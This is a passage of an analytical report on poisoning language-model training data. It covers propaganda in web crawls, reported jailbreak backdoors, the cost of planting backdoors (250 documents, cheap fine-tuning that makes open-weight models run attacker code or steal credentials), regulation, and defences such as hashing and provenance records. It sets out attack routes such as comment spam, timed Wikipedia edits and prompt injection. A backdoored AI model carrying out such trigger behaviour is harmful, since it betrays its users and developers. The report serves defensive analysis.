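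The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave during the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The study attributes this mainly to the way the assistants retrieve pages.

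#### Propaganda in training data

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, examines whether the Pravda network influences language models through their training data. The lab found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, had learned particular articles by giving it the opening sentence and checking whether it continued with the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so this test could not show whether the network had influenced a model.

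Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab concludes that a page in Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in a model's training data. The model may also have trained on some of those pages without memorising them, because models recite text more readily when they have seen it many times.

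The RT article is good evidence that state propaganda gets into training data, but DFRLab did not test whether the article changed the model's answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine. The lab predicts that Pravda's articles will "almost certainly" skew future models. The prediction is most plausible for obscure claims, which face little competition from other text in training, just as they do in search. At least one developer already guards against this by removing the network's domains from the training data of a multilingual model (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

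### Jailbreaks and unconfirmed backdoors

People also post jailbreaks online, and crawlers collect them. A model trained on many examples of a jailbreak followed by a compliant answer might learn to comply when a prompt contains that jailbreak, which would amount to a backdoor. In the closest reported case, cited in *AI Integrity*, "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories and DeepSeek R1 later responded to it.

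It is hard to prove that training caused such a response. A chatbot with search might have fetched the text, and many jailbreaks work on models that never trained on them. A convincing test would turn search off and try the same prompt on a similar model trained without the planted text. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for DeepSeek R1, so the reported backdoor remains unconfirmed.

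Evidence for other models is no stronger. In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* said there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned widely used open-source models. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor stays hidden and a company that found one might not announce it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance that a frontier model contains an outsider's backdoor at 5%, and the chance that the public would have heard about such a backdoor at 10%. Hearing nothing should lower the 5% to about 4.5%.

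### What the low prices pay for

Most of the very low prices quoted for "poisoning AI" have little to do with pretraining. In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, in about an hour and for less than $100 (Priyadarshini, 2026, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*). According to ThreatCluster (2026), she fine-tuned the model on ten malicious examples, after which it could run an attacker's code. In a similar test, the company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 to make a model of 7 billion parameters steal login credentials when it encountered a trigger phrase (slabb, *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*).

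These attackers controlled all of the training they paid for, so they did not need to get past a crawler, a filter or another company's post-training. They would still need to persuade people to download the altered copy, and the prices don't include the cost of that. An outsider who poisons a developer's pretraining data pays to get the text into the data, while the developer pays for the training.

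The 250-document figure has the opposite gap. It leaves out the work of getting the documents into the training data, because the experimenters put them there directly. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) tells business readers that it takes no more than 250 documents to open a backdoor in a language model. A reader could easily think that an attacker only has to write the documents. The table compares the figures.

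| Figure | What it achieves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 (Paxton-Fear) | A copy of an open-weight model that runs an attacker's code | Persuading people to use the copy |
| Under $50 (ProjectDiscovery) | A copy of an open-weight model that steals credentials | Persuading people to use the copy |
| $60 a year (Carlini and colleagues) | Control of 0.01% of an image dataset | Text corpora, where buying old domains works much less well |
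| 20 minutes and one web page | A false answer through search | Lasting effects, since the answer depends on the page |
| 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) | Gibberish after a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Getting the documents into the corpus, and post-training |
| About 6,400 comments, after searching 190,000 pages (Graf and colleagues) | 250 short comments in a public corpus | Whether such short texts would plant a backdoor |

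Only the last two rows describe parts of an outsider's attack on pretraining. Nobody seems to have published a credible dollar price for the complete attack on a frontier model.

### Reasons to raise the estimate

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant, so larger corpora don't offer the protection they seemed to when that number was assumed to be a fixed percentage of the corpus. Souly and colleagues also argue that larger corpora offer more places to insert text, but this is less certain. A bigger corpus shortens the attacker's search only if it raises the probability that a given page is included. That probability rises when a developer accepts a larger share of the web, but not when it adds synthetic text or repeats data it already has. If the developer also tightens its filters enough to halve the probability, the attacker must search 380,000 pages instead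 of 190,000, however large the corpus has become.

Agents make a successful attack more harmful. A chatbot that produces gibberish wastes its user's time, but a backdoored coding agent can run an attacker's code, as Minnich and colleagues warn. Agents would have increased the expected harm even if the estimated number of poisoned documents needed for an attack had not changed. If a lower number also makes a successful attack more likely, the two effects multiply, because expected harm is the probability of a successful attack times the harm it causes.

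The 250 documents produced gibberish. When Hu and colleagues used the same number to plant a harmful command, the finished agents never issued it. So far, nobody has demonstrated an attack that combines the low document count of the first experiment with the potential damage of the second.

A third reason for concern is that many models share the same sources. DFRLab describes Common Crawl as a backbone of training data for many models, particularly those built outside the frontier laboratories. An attacker who gets text into it once may affect all of these models. The failures would also be correlated. Suppose 20 models each have a 1% chance of containing a certain backdoor. The expected number of backdoored models is 0.2 whether or not the chances are linked. If they are independent, the chance that all 20 have the backdoor is practically zero, but if they depend entirely on one shared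 source, it is 1%. This matters to a company that plans to switch to another model when its own fails, because the replacement may have the same backdoor.

Developers who use the same archive may still train on different data, because they filter it in their own ways. A shared source also lets one good audit protect many developers, which is why DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl, but an audit can only remove poison that the auditors recognise. Of the three arguments, the one about shared sources is probably the strongest reason for a higher estimate for smaller developers, who are more likely to use public data with little extra filtering.

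### Reasons to leave it alone or lower it

Anthropic argues that the new result does little to help attackers, because access to the training data already limited them more than the number of documents they needed. This is convincing for attackers with very easy access or none. A contractor who supplies fine-tuning data could already include thousands of poisoned examples, and someone whose pages never pass the filters gains nothing from needing fewer of them.

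This argument is less convincing for a spammer, who has a small chance of success on each page but can try a great many. For this attacker, getting access is easier when the attack needs fewer documents, because there are fewer pages to try. The lower document count cuts the search from nearly 7 billion pages to about 190,000, if short comments work as well as the long documents in the experiments.

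Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The defender can later invent a new test and apply it to pages the developer has already collected, which the attacker can no longer change.

This advantage does little for a developer that doesn't search its data for poison or searches for the wrong kind. An attacker can test poison against public filters before publishing it, and some poison passes even a judge that knows how the attack works. Because developers collect new data for each model, an attacker can also learn from the defences used on the last one. And if a developer discovers a backdoor only after release, people may already have been using the model for months. The advantage is greatest when the developer keeps its training data, because it can then search the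 data again when it learns of a new attack.

Some planted behaviours don't survive post-training. This is a good reason to think that the risk is low, but a weaker reason to leave the estimate unchanged when the attack gets cheaper. If only one behaviour in ten survives, the risk is a tenth of what it would otherwise be both before and after the attack gets cheaper, so it rises by the same proportion as if they all survived. The survival rate also varies a great deal between behaviours.

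The most practical objection is that attackers have easier options. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood can spend 20 minutes writing a web page and see the result the next day. Someone who wants to control an agent can use prompt injection, hiding instructions where the agent will read them. Poisoning a pretraining run takes much more work, and the attacker may wait months to find out whether it succeeded. Even if poisoning became much easier, it might attract few people as long as prompt injection remained easier still.

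However, a trained-in behaviour has advantages that may be worth the wait. It leaves no page for a user to inspect, it works when search is off, and blocking a website does not remove it. An attacker may also be able to target both search and training with the same pages. The Pravda network's pages can turn up in today's searches and in next year's training data, so reaching the training data costs its operators almost nothing extra.

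### A hundredfold fall in cost

Cost affects risk indirectly, through the factors in the risk chain. It mainly affects the probability that somebody attempts the attack, but it can also affect the probability of inclusion if the attacker spends the savings on placing more text.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that an attack used to cost $1 million and now costs $10,000. If the poison gets into the data, the model learns the behaviour with probability 0.8, and the behaviour then survives post-training with probability 0.25. A successful attack does $100 million of damage. For a small group that could rarely raise $1 million, the expected loss before the price fell was

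0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × $100 million = $50,000

The first factor is the chance of an attempt, the second is the chance of inclusion, and the last 0.5 is the chance that nobody finds the backdoor in time. Only these three factors vary in the table. An arrow shows a change after the fall in cost.

| Situation | Attempt | Included | Not found | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
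| Small group, held back by cost | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
| Rich group that could afford either price | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Small group, but the developer uses only vetted sources | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.5 | $100 | $3,000 |
| Small group, and the developer improves its defences | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.4 | $50,000 | $480,000 |
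| Rich group, and the developer improves its defences | 0.30 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 0.5 → 0.4 | $1.5 million | $480,000 |

If cost was what stopped attackers, the risk rises thirtyfold rather than a hundredfold, because it depends on the number of attempts and not everyone who can afford an attack will try one. The risk stays the same if the attacker could always afford it. Vetted sources do not prevent the increase, but they keep the expected loss so small that it hardly matters.

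In the last row, the risk falls because the rich group was already a threat and the developer improves its defenses after learning that the attack is cheap. Anthropic made essentially this argument for publishing the October 2025 results. The argument depends on developers responding, and they say too little about their data pipelines for outsiders to check whether they do.

The estimated amount of poisoned data needed to plant a gibberish backdoor in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens fell by a factor of about 36,000 compared with the old assumption that 0.1% of the corpus must be poisoned, but by a factor of only about 360 compared with the lowest poisoning rate that had already worked.

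The case closest to the first row is an experienced spammer who wants to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, so the estimate for that attack should go up. The new document count changes little for Poison Fountain, or for a contractor with access to fine-tuning data, who could already supply enough documents.

The Pravda network is harder to classify. Its 40,000 archived pages fall far short of 9 million, but if filters removed 99% of them, 400 would remain, which is more than the gibberish backdoor needed. The network could therefore have enough pages to plant a simple backdoor. But its operators publish propaganda without a trigger, and no experiment has shown that a few hundred pages can change a frontier model's answers about a war that thousands of other sources cover.

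## What do laws and standards require of training data?

No law or standard that applied in December 2026 would likely expose a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus. Most rules about training data concern copyright, privacy or illegal content, and developers can comply by describing their data or removing prohibited material. The few rules that address poisoning are mostly voluntary or not yet in effect.

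| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | Model providers that sign it | Voluntary |
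| California, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Applies since January 2026, under challenge in court |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Due to apply from January 2027 |
| US guidance on AI data security | Any organisation that uses AI | Voluntary |
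| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers and operators of AI systems | Voluntary |
| Two Chinese national standards | Providers of generative AI services to the public | In effect since November 2025, formally recommended |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, names data poisoning in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. The duty extends to "pre-trained components", so a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model has to consider whether that model contains a backdoor.

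That company usually cannot inspect the model's pretraining data. Article 25 requires its supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The rules for high-risk systems could therefore reach the developers of general-purpose models indirectly, although those rules do not require anyone to search a pretraining corpus for poison.

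Under Article 10, which covers data quality, providers must record where data came from and how they prepared it, check for biases, and use datasets that are representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A poisoned document is arguably an error, but 250 of them among billions would not make a dataset unrepresentative, and a provider could complete every bias check without finding one.

None of this applies yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under the amendment, a high-risk product also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions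 in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

How much Article 15 will require depends largely on technical standards that do not exist yet. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* is an attempt to connect the law's terms with machine-learning research, partly to help the people writing these standards. Until the standards are finished, providers have no agreed measure of how much protection against poisoning is enough.

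### General-purpose models in the European Union

Large language models fall under separate rules, which already apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the 2026 amendment did not postpone these rules. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

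Article 53 requires these companies to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. A company has to name the large public datasets and web crawlers it used, give the period of collection and describe the scraped content. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it must also list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped.

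If a crawl covers 10 million domains, the summary would name a million of them but no individual pages. If an attacker posted one comment on each of 250 popular websites, many of those sites might be on the list, but they would look normal. A small website that the attacker built for the purpose would probably fall in the 90% that the company can leave out.

The list could be more useful against a campaign that researchers already know about. The Pravda network's 40,000 archived pages average about 270 for each of its roughly 150 sites, which may be enough to put some of the sites in the top 10%. Anyone who knows the network's domains could then check the summary to see whether a company had scraped them, but the summary would not show whether the company's filters later removed their pages.

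The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary helps copyright holders judge what kinds of content a company used and whether the company respected the conditions for mining that content. A list of large sources is reasonable for that purpose, because a publisher mainly wants to know whether its own website is on it.

Companies must also keep more detailed technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. It covers where the data came from, how the company filtered it, and what it did to detect unsuitable sources. An official could learn from this whether a company checks for poisoned data at all, but would not see the training data itself. Most open-source models are exempt from this requirement, but not from the public summary requirement.

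Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A backdoor found before it did any harm would probably not count as a serious incident, so the developer could fix it without telling anyone.

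Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are in the systemic-risk category. That chapter lists filtering training data among possible safety measures. Its security commitments concentrate on unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, but an attacker can poison training data without unauthorised access by posting text where a crawler will find it. The code also covers insider threats, which are closer to the case of a contractor who poisons fine-tuning data.

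### American laws and guidance

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data before they offer a system to people in the state. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection dates, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

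A summary of this kind can be very general. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Developers can also give ranges and estimates for the size of datasets that keep changing. If a developer reported between 5 and 10 billion documents, the figure would be equally accurate whether or not 250 of them were poisoned. A developer that never checks for poison still complies if it accurately describes the cleaning it did.

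xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has sued over even this much disclosure, arguing that the law compels it to speak and to give away trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it and criticised xAI for relying on generalisations and hypotheticals, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

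California's other main AI law, SB 53, deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks, and must report certain serious incidents to the state. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, but it does not have to explain how developers vet training data.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less, so duties that apply to individual frontier models may not cover them. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach. Neither law would expose poisoned documents, although a backdoor that caused a disaster could trigger a report.

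Federal agencies give more relevant advice, but it is not binding. In May 2025, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in other countries published guidance on AI data security. It describes both attacks that Carlini and colleagues found, which use expired domains and timed edits. The agencies recommend using reliable sources, recording where data came from, and protecting it with hashes and digital signatures.

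Hashes reveal later changes to a file, so they help against the expired-domain attack. They don't help against a poisoned comment that was on the page when the crawler saved it, because the saved page would still match its hash.

The taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology is also voluntary. It gives developers and regulators common definitions of poisoning and possible defences against it, but contains no test that a training corpus must pass.

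### The British code and the standard built on it

The UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, acknowledges that public training data may be poisoned and that developers will probably discover this only after training, if at all. Under the code, developers should therefore record how they obtained the data, including the address of each scraped page and the date and time they collected it. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical standard based on the code later that year.

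Such records would let a developer respond quickly once an attack was known, though they would not help it discover one. If researchers announced that somebody had planted text on 250 particular pages, the developer could check within hours whether it had trained on them. The time of collection matters because pages change. If a Wikipedia article contained poisoned text for only 40 minutes, the address alone would not show whether the developer had copied the poisoned version.

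Storing these records would cost little. At 100 bytes per page, the addresses and dates for 10 billion pages take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. But the code is voluntary, and outsiders can't tell which frontier developers follow it.

### China's national standards

China has the most detailed requirements for training data. Two national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) covers AI services as a whole, and *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) addresses training data in more detail.

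Both are formally recommendations, but providers have a strong reason to follow the basic standard because it supports the official filing of services that can influence public opinion. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given the intense competition among Chinese AI companies.

A provider must examine a random sample from each source before collecting data from it. In the basic standard, a source can be a domain name, a supplier or a public dataset. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the provider may not use the source. After collecting data, the provider must repeat the test on what it collected.

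The prohibited information falls into 29 categories, including incitement to subversion, discrimination, copyright infringement and violations of privacy. A planted falsehood might count as "false and harmful information", but neither gibberish after a trigger nor a technical note that links a file path to a command obviously fits any category.

The training-data standard mentions poisoning separately. It describes attackers who add large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant data to make a model worse overall, and others who add data with particular features to make the model give wrong answers to particular inputs. The second description fits a backdoor. The standard only recommends that providers look for poisoned data, and its assessment procedure lists this check as optional, so a provider can pass the assessment without doing it.

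The basic standard requires regular inspections for backdoors. Assessors check that the provider has a technical plan and keeps records of its inspections. There is no minimum detection rate, so a provider could pass by running a weak scanner that finds nothing.

Some of the other requirements would help against attackers who supply data or work on it:

- Suppliers of commercial data must vouch for its source, quality and safety, and the provider must review the evidence.
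- The person who labels data for a task may not also review it, and a reviewer must approve every example used for safety training.
- Providers must check fine-tuning data for specialised fields for false, misleading, invented or altered content.
- When providers fine-tune on text from another AI service, they must record the service, its version and the date.

The last of these would help if a model that generated training data turned out to be poisoned, because a provider could find everything that model had produced. The standard also requires each scraped item to keep its web address throughout processing. As with the British code, this helps a provider trace poison that somebody has already identified.

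### What an inspection of 4,000 documents can find

Both Chinese standards require assessors to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% of them must be free of the listed risks. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

Suppose a corpus of *N* documents contains *K* poisoned ones, and the assessors read *n* documents at random. The chance that they read at least one poisoned document is

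1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)^*n*

When the poison is very rare, this is approximately *n* × *K*/*N*. With 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion and a sample of 4,000, the result is

4,000 × 250 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.0001

Assessors would come across even one of the 250 in only one inspection in 10,000. They would then have to recognise it, which may be difficult if it looks like a routine technical note.

The assessors would need to sample about 120 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Reading them at one minute each would take one person roughly 1,000 years of full-time work.

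The same sample of 4,000 would do much better against the amounts of poison that researchers used to consider necessary.

| Poisoned documents among 10 billion | Share of documents | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1% | 98% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 4% |
| 250 | 0.0000025% | 0.01% |

The software check would almost certainly sample some poisoned documents but probably not flag them. A 10% sample of this corpus is a billion documents and would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones, but the software uses keywords and classifiers to look for prohibited content. Even a detector built for poison would probably raise so many false alarms that the few poisoned documents it caught would be hard to pick out.

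### Why a percentage limit does not stop a backdoor

Finding a poisoned document would not make a corpus fail the assessment, because up to 160 of the 4,000 documents checked manually can be unacceptable. The same 4% allowance across the whole corpus would be 400 million documents.

The 5% limit for each source is just as loose. A website with 5,000 pages could contain 250 poisoned ones without exceeding it, even if the assessors recognised all of them. An attacker who posted one comment on each of 250 large websites would stay far below the limit on each.

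For illegal content, a percentage is a sensible measure. A model trained on a small share of abusive text should be less likely to produce abuse than one trained on a large share, and a few bad pages on a big website are no reason to reject the rest. Similarly, the general damage that Halder and colleagues measured depended on the poison rate.

A percentage limit may offer little protection against simple backdoors, because the experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of the data. If a fixed share were needed, a limit below it would offer some protection. A limit of 0.1% would be 50 times as strict as China's limit for sources and equal to the rate that earlier poisoning studies typically used. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, it would still permit 10 million poisoned ones, 40,000 times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed,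 and the permitted number would grow with the corpus.

China issued both standards in April 2025, six months before those experiments, and did not design the percentage limits to catch backdoors. A corpus that meets the limits could still be poisoned.

### Disclosure and integrity

Disclosure rules require a developer to tell the public or an official what data it used, while integrity rules are meant to ensure that nobody has tampered with that data. A developer can fully comply with disclosure rules and still train on poisoned data. For example, it may correctly record that a page came from a certain website on a certain day and that the owner allowed crawling, even though a stranger had added a poisoned comment to the page the day before.

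Disclosure can still support integrity by helping outsiders identify which companies to ask about a known problem, though the summaries alone would not reveal the problem. If researchers discover poison in a public dataset, the European summaries should show which companies used that dataset, at least if it was a large one. California's summaries may do the same when a developer names its sources.

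Publishing the sources of training data may also help attackers. An attacker who knows which domains supplied the most text to a model can look there for pages that accept comments. Publication probably helps little with large, well-known websites, which an attacker would assume are in the training data anyway. It could help more with a small specialist dataset that a developer uses repeatedly.

Rules written for copyright and privacy can also raise or lower the risk of poisoning. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether they bought or licensed their data. If this encourages them to license more, fewer documents will come from pages that anyone can edit. On the other hand, China's standards forbid providers from collecting pages whose owners have refused crawling. If reputable publishers refuse more often than spam sites do, a larger share of the remaining data will come from sites that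 an attacker could use.

Deletion rules conflict more directly with efforts to detect poisoning. The Chinese training-data standard requires providers to delete personal information on request and to promptly delete the temporary data that filtering produces. Both rules protect privacy, but a developer that learns of a new attack can search only the data it has kept. Text that a filter rejected can also be evidence of an attempted attack. For example, if a filter rejects all but a few of several hundred similar comments, a provider that has deleted the rejected ones would see only the few that got through.

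## What should developers and auditors do about training data?

Developers should keep a copy of everything a model trains on, record where each document came from, handle text that anyone can post separately, and vet their data vendors. These measures make attacks harder and investigations faster, but developers cannot use them to show that a corpus is free of poison. For agents, limiting what the deployed model may do protects better against a few hundred poisoned documents, because the limits can work even if the poison gets through.

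### Hashes stop later tampering

Carlini and colleagues proposed that the maintainers of image datasets publish a hash, or fingerprint, of every image as they first saw it. Anyone who downloads the image later computes the hash again and discards the image if the two hashes differ. This stops the expired-domain attack.

Requiring images to match their original hashes also discards many harmless ones, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. When Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images collected in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would have lost 62% of the images still online. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep the resized and re-encoded images, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

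American security agencies and their partners recommend that curators also re-scrape their datasets regularly, according to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*. Re-scraping would produce new hashes that match the current images, but if an attacker already owned the domain, the new hashes would match the attacker's images.

Hashes also protect only those who check them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but for each dataset only one popular download script verified them.

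### Snapshots that are harder to time

To counter timed edits to Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order, so that an attacker has to keep a bad edit in place for the whole run. If editors take Δ hours on average to catch vandalism and the run lasts *T* hours, the share of articles this protects is roughly

1 − Δ/*T*

If Δ is 2.5 hours and *T* is 24 hours, the result is about 90%. This estimate assumes that the attacker does not use new accounts to restore the edit.

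A more thorough defence is to copy each article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections made by trusted editors. Other editors' corrections are excluded because an attacker could use the wait to delete good text. On the English Wikipedia, lengthening the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many would remain. If the 6.5% chance of a timed edit being included also fell to a fifth, an attacker would need about 19,000 edits to place 250 poisoned articles, up from 3,850.

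These figures include only edits that somebody eventually reverted. They leave out subtle edits that nobody notices, and waiting a day does not stop those.

Neither defence works for Common Crawl, which has no editors and no trusted original to compare a page with. Carlini and colleagues consider trusting content only if it appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to poison many similar sites. Content from the Pravda network might well pass this test, since its roughly 150 sites republish the same kind of material.

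### Handling strangers' text separately

Ordinary filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a poisoned comment is more likely to pass when the article above it is good. Graf and colleagues propose that developers separate comments from the main text during extraction, then remove them or filter them more strictly. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

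A developer could extend this into tiers of sources, with edited publications at the top, ordinary websites in the middle and anonymous text at the bottom. It should apply the strictest checks to data that is repeated or used late in training, where poison is likely to have the most effect.

If the developer down-weights anonymous comments by keeping only one in ten, the attacker has to post ten times as many to get the same amount of poison into the training data. A filter that caught 90% of the poison would have the same effect. Down-weighting doesn't require anyone to recognise the poison, but it also discards 90% of the harmless comments.

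Removing all comments would be more effective, although no software will recognise every one. If the software caught 95% of them, an attacker would need about 128,000 comments instead of 6,400 to place 250, or fewer if they chose sites whose comments the software misses. Covering most sites should be feasible, because WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found. A few changes to WordPress, such as requiring accounts or limiting how fast anyone can post, could therefore also protect a large part of the web at the source.

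Stripping comments does not work for forums and question-and-answer sites, because strangers write the main text. A developer who drops these sites loses some of the web's best explanations of programming and household repairs.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing the same page across successive crawls and flagging it if new comments appear. This would catch a comment added to an old article but miss one already there at the first crawl, and it would flag every page with an active discussion. A developer could borrow the waiting period from the Wikipedia defence and keep a comment only if it is still there in a later crawl. How much this would help depends on how often site owners delete such comments, which neither study measured.

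### What provenance records contain

Provenance records help a developer find poison that the measures described so far fail to keep out. *AI Integrity*, by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, recommends most of the records in the table.

| Stage | Record | What it helps a developer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Address, time of collection and hash of each page | Whether the crawler copied a page while poison was on it |
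| Curation | Every filter and change applied to the text | Which step let the poison through or introduced it |
| Synthetic data | The model that wrote each example | Which examples came from a poisoned model |
| Purchase | The supplier and the chain of people who handled the data | What else the same person supplied |
| Training | The documents in each batch | When the model saw the poison |

Records for synthetic data matter because a model can pass hidden traits to another model through text that looks unrelated to those traits. *AI Integrity* warns that one form of this, subliminal learning, occurs when both models derive from the same base model, as they do when a company trains a model on its own output.

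Banerjee and Aarne also consider saving the model's parameters after every training step, but expect storage to be a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so saving 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Storing 15 trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes per token, takes only 60 terabytes, a trivial amount for a company that can afford the training run.

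### How signing works

A record is of little use if an attacker can change it. To sign a record, a developer computes its hash and encrypts that hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

A developer can cover 10 billion documents with one signature. It hashes each document, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats. After about 34 rounds, one 32-byte hash remains, and the developer signs it. Changing any document would change that hash. To prove later that a particular page was in the corpus, the developer has to show only about 34 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

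*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes entering dataset hashes in a public log before training begins. Companies could add entries to the log but not change old ones, so they could not quietly rewrite their records after an incident. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar log for public datasets, modelled on the one that helps expose fraudulent website certificates.

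A published hash does not prove that the model trained on that corpus and nothing else. Some researchers try to close this gap with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a method that ties a model to signed, authorised datasets without proving every step of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a method meant to prove which batches a developer used.

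Everyday practice lags well behind these designs. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the Data Provenance Initiative found missing or ambiguous records across widely used datasets. Tools such as MLflow2PROV can now extract a history automatically from common machine-learning software, but they cannot recover details that nobody recorded. Language models can guess where undocumented data came from, but they may make up the answer.

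### A poisoned comment with perfect records

Suppose the prankster from Lower Quillbury posts a comment under a recipe on a national newspaper's website. The comment mentions the village and continues in verse. A crawler saves the page the next morning, and the developer records its address, the time and its hash. The page passes the quality classifier because of the recipe. The developer signs the record and publishes the hash of the whole corpus before training starts.

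Every signature is valid and an inspector would find nothing wrong, because the records show where the text came from, not whether it is harmless.

The same problem occurs in software. In June 2026, according to StepSecurity, an attacker used a genuine contributor's account to add malicious files to one of Microsoft's public code repositories. The files ran code when a developer opened the repository in certain AI coding tools. Because the account was known, the name on the change did not look suspicious.

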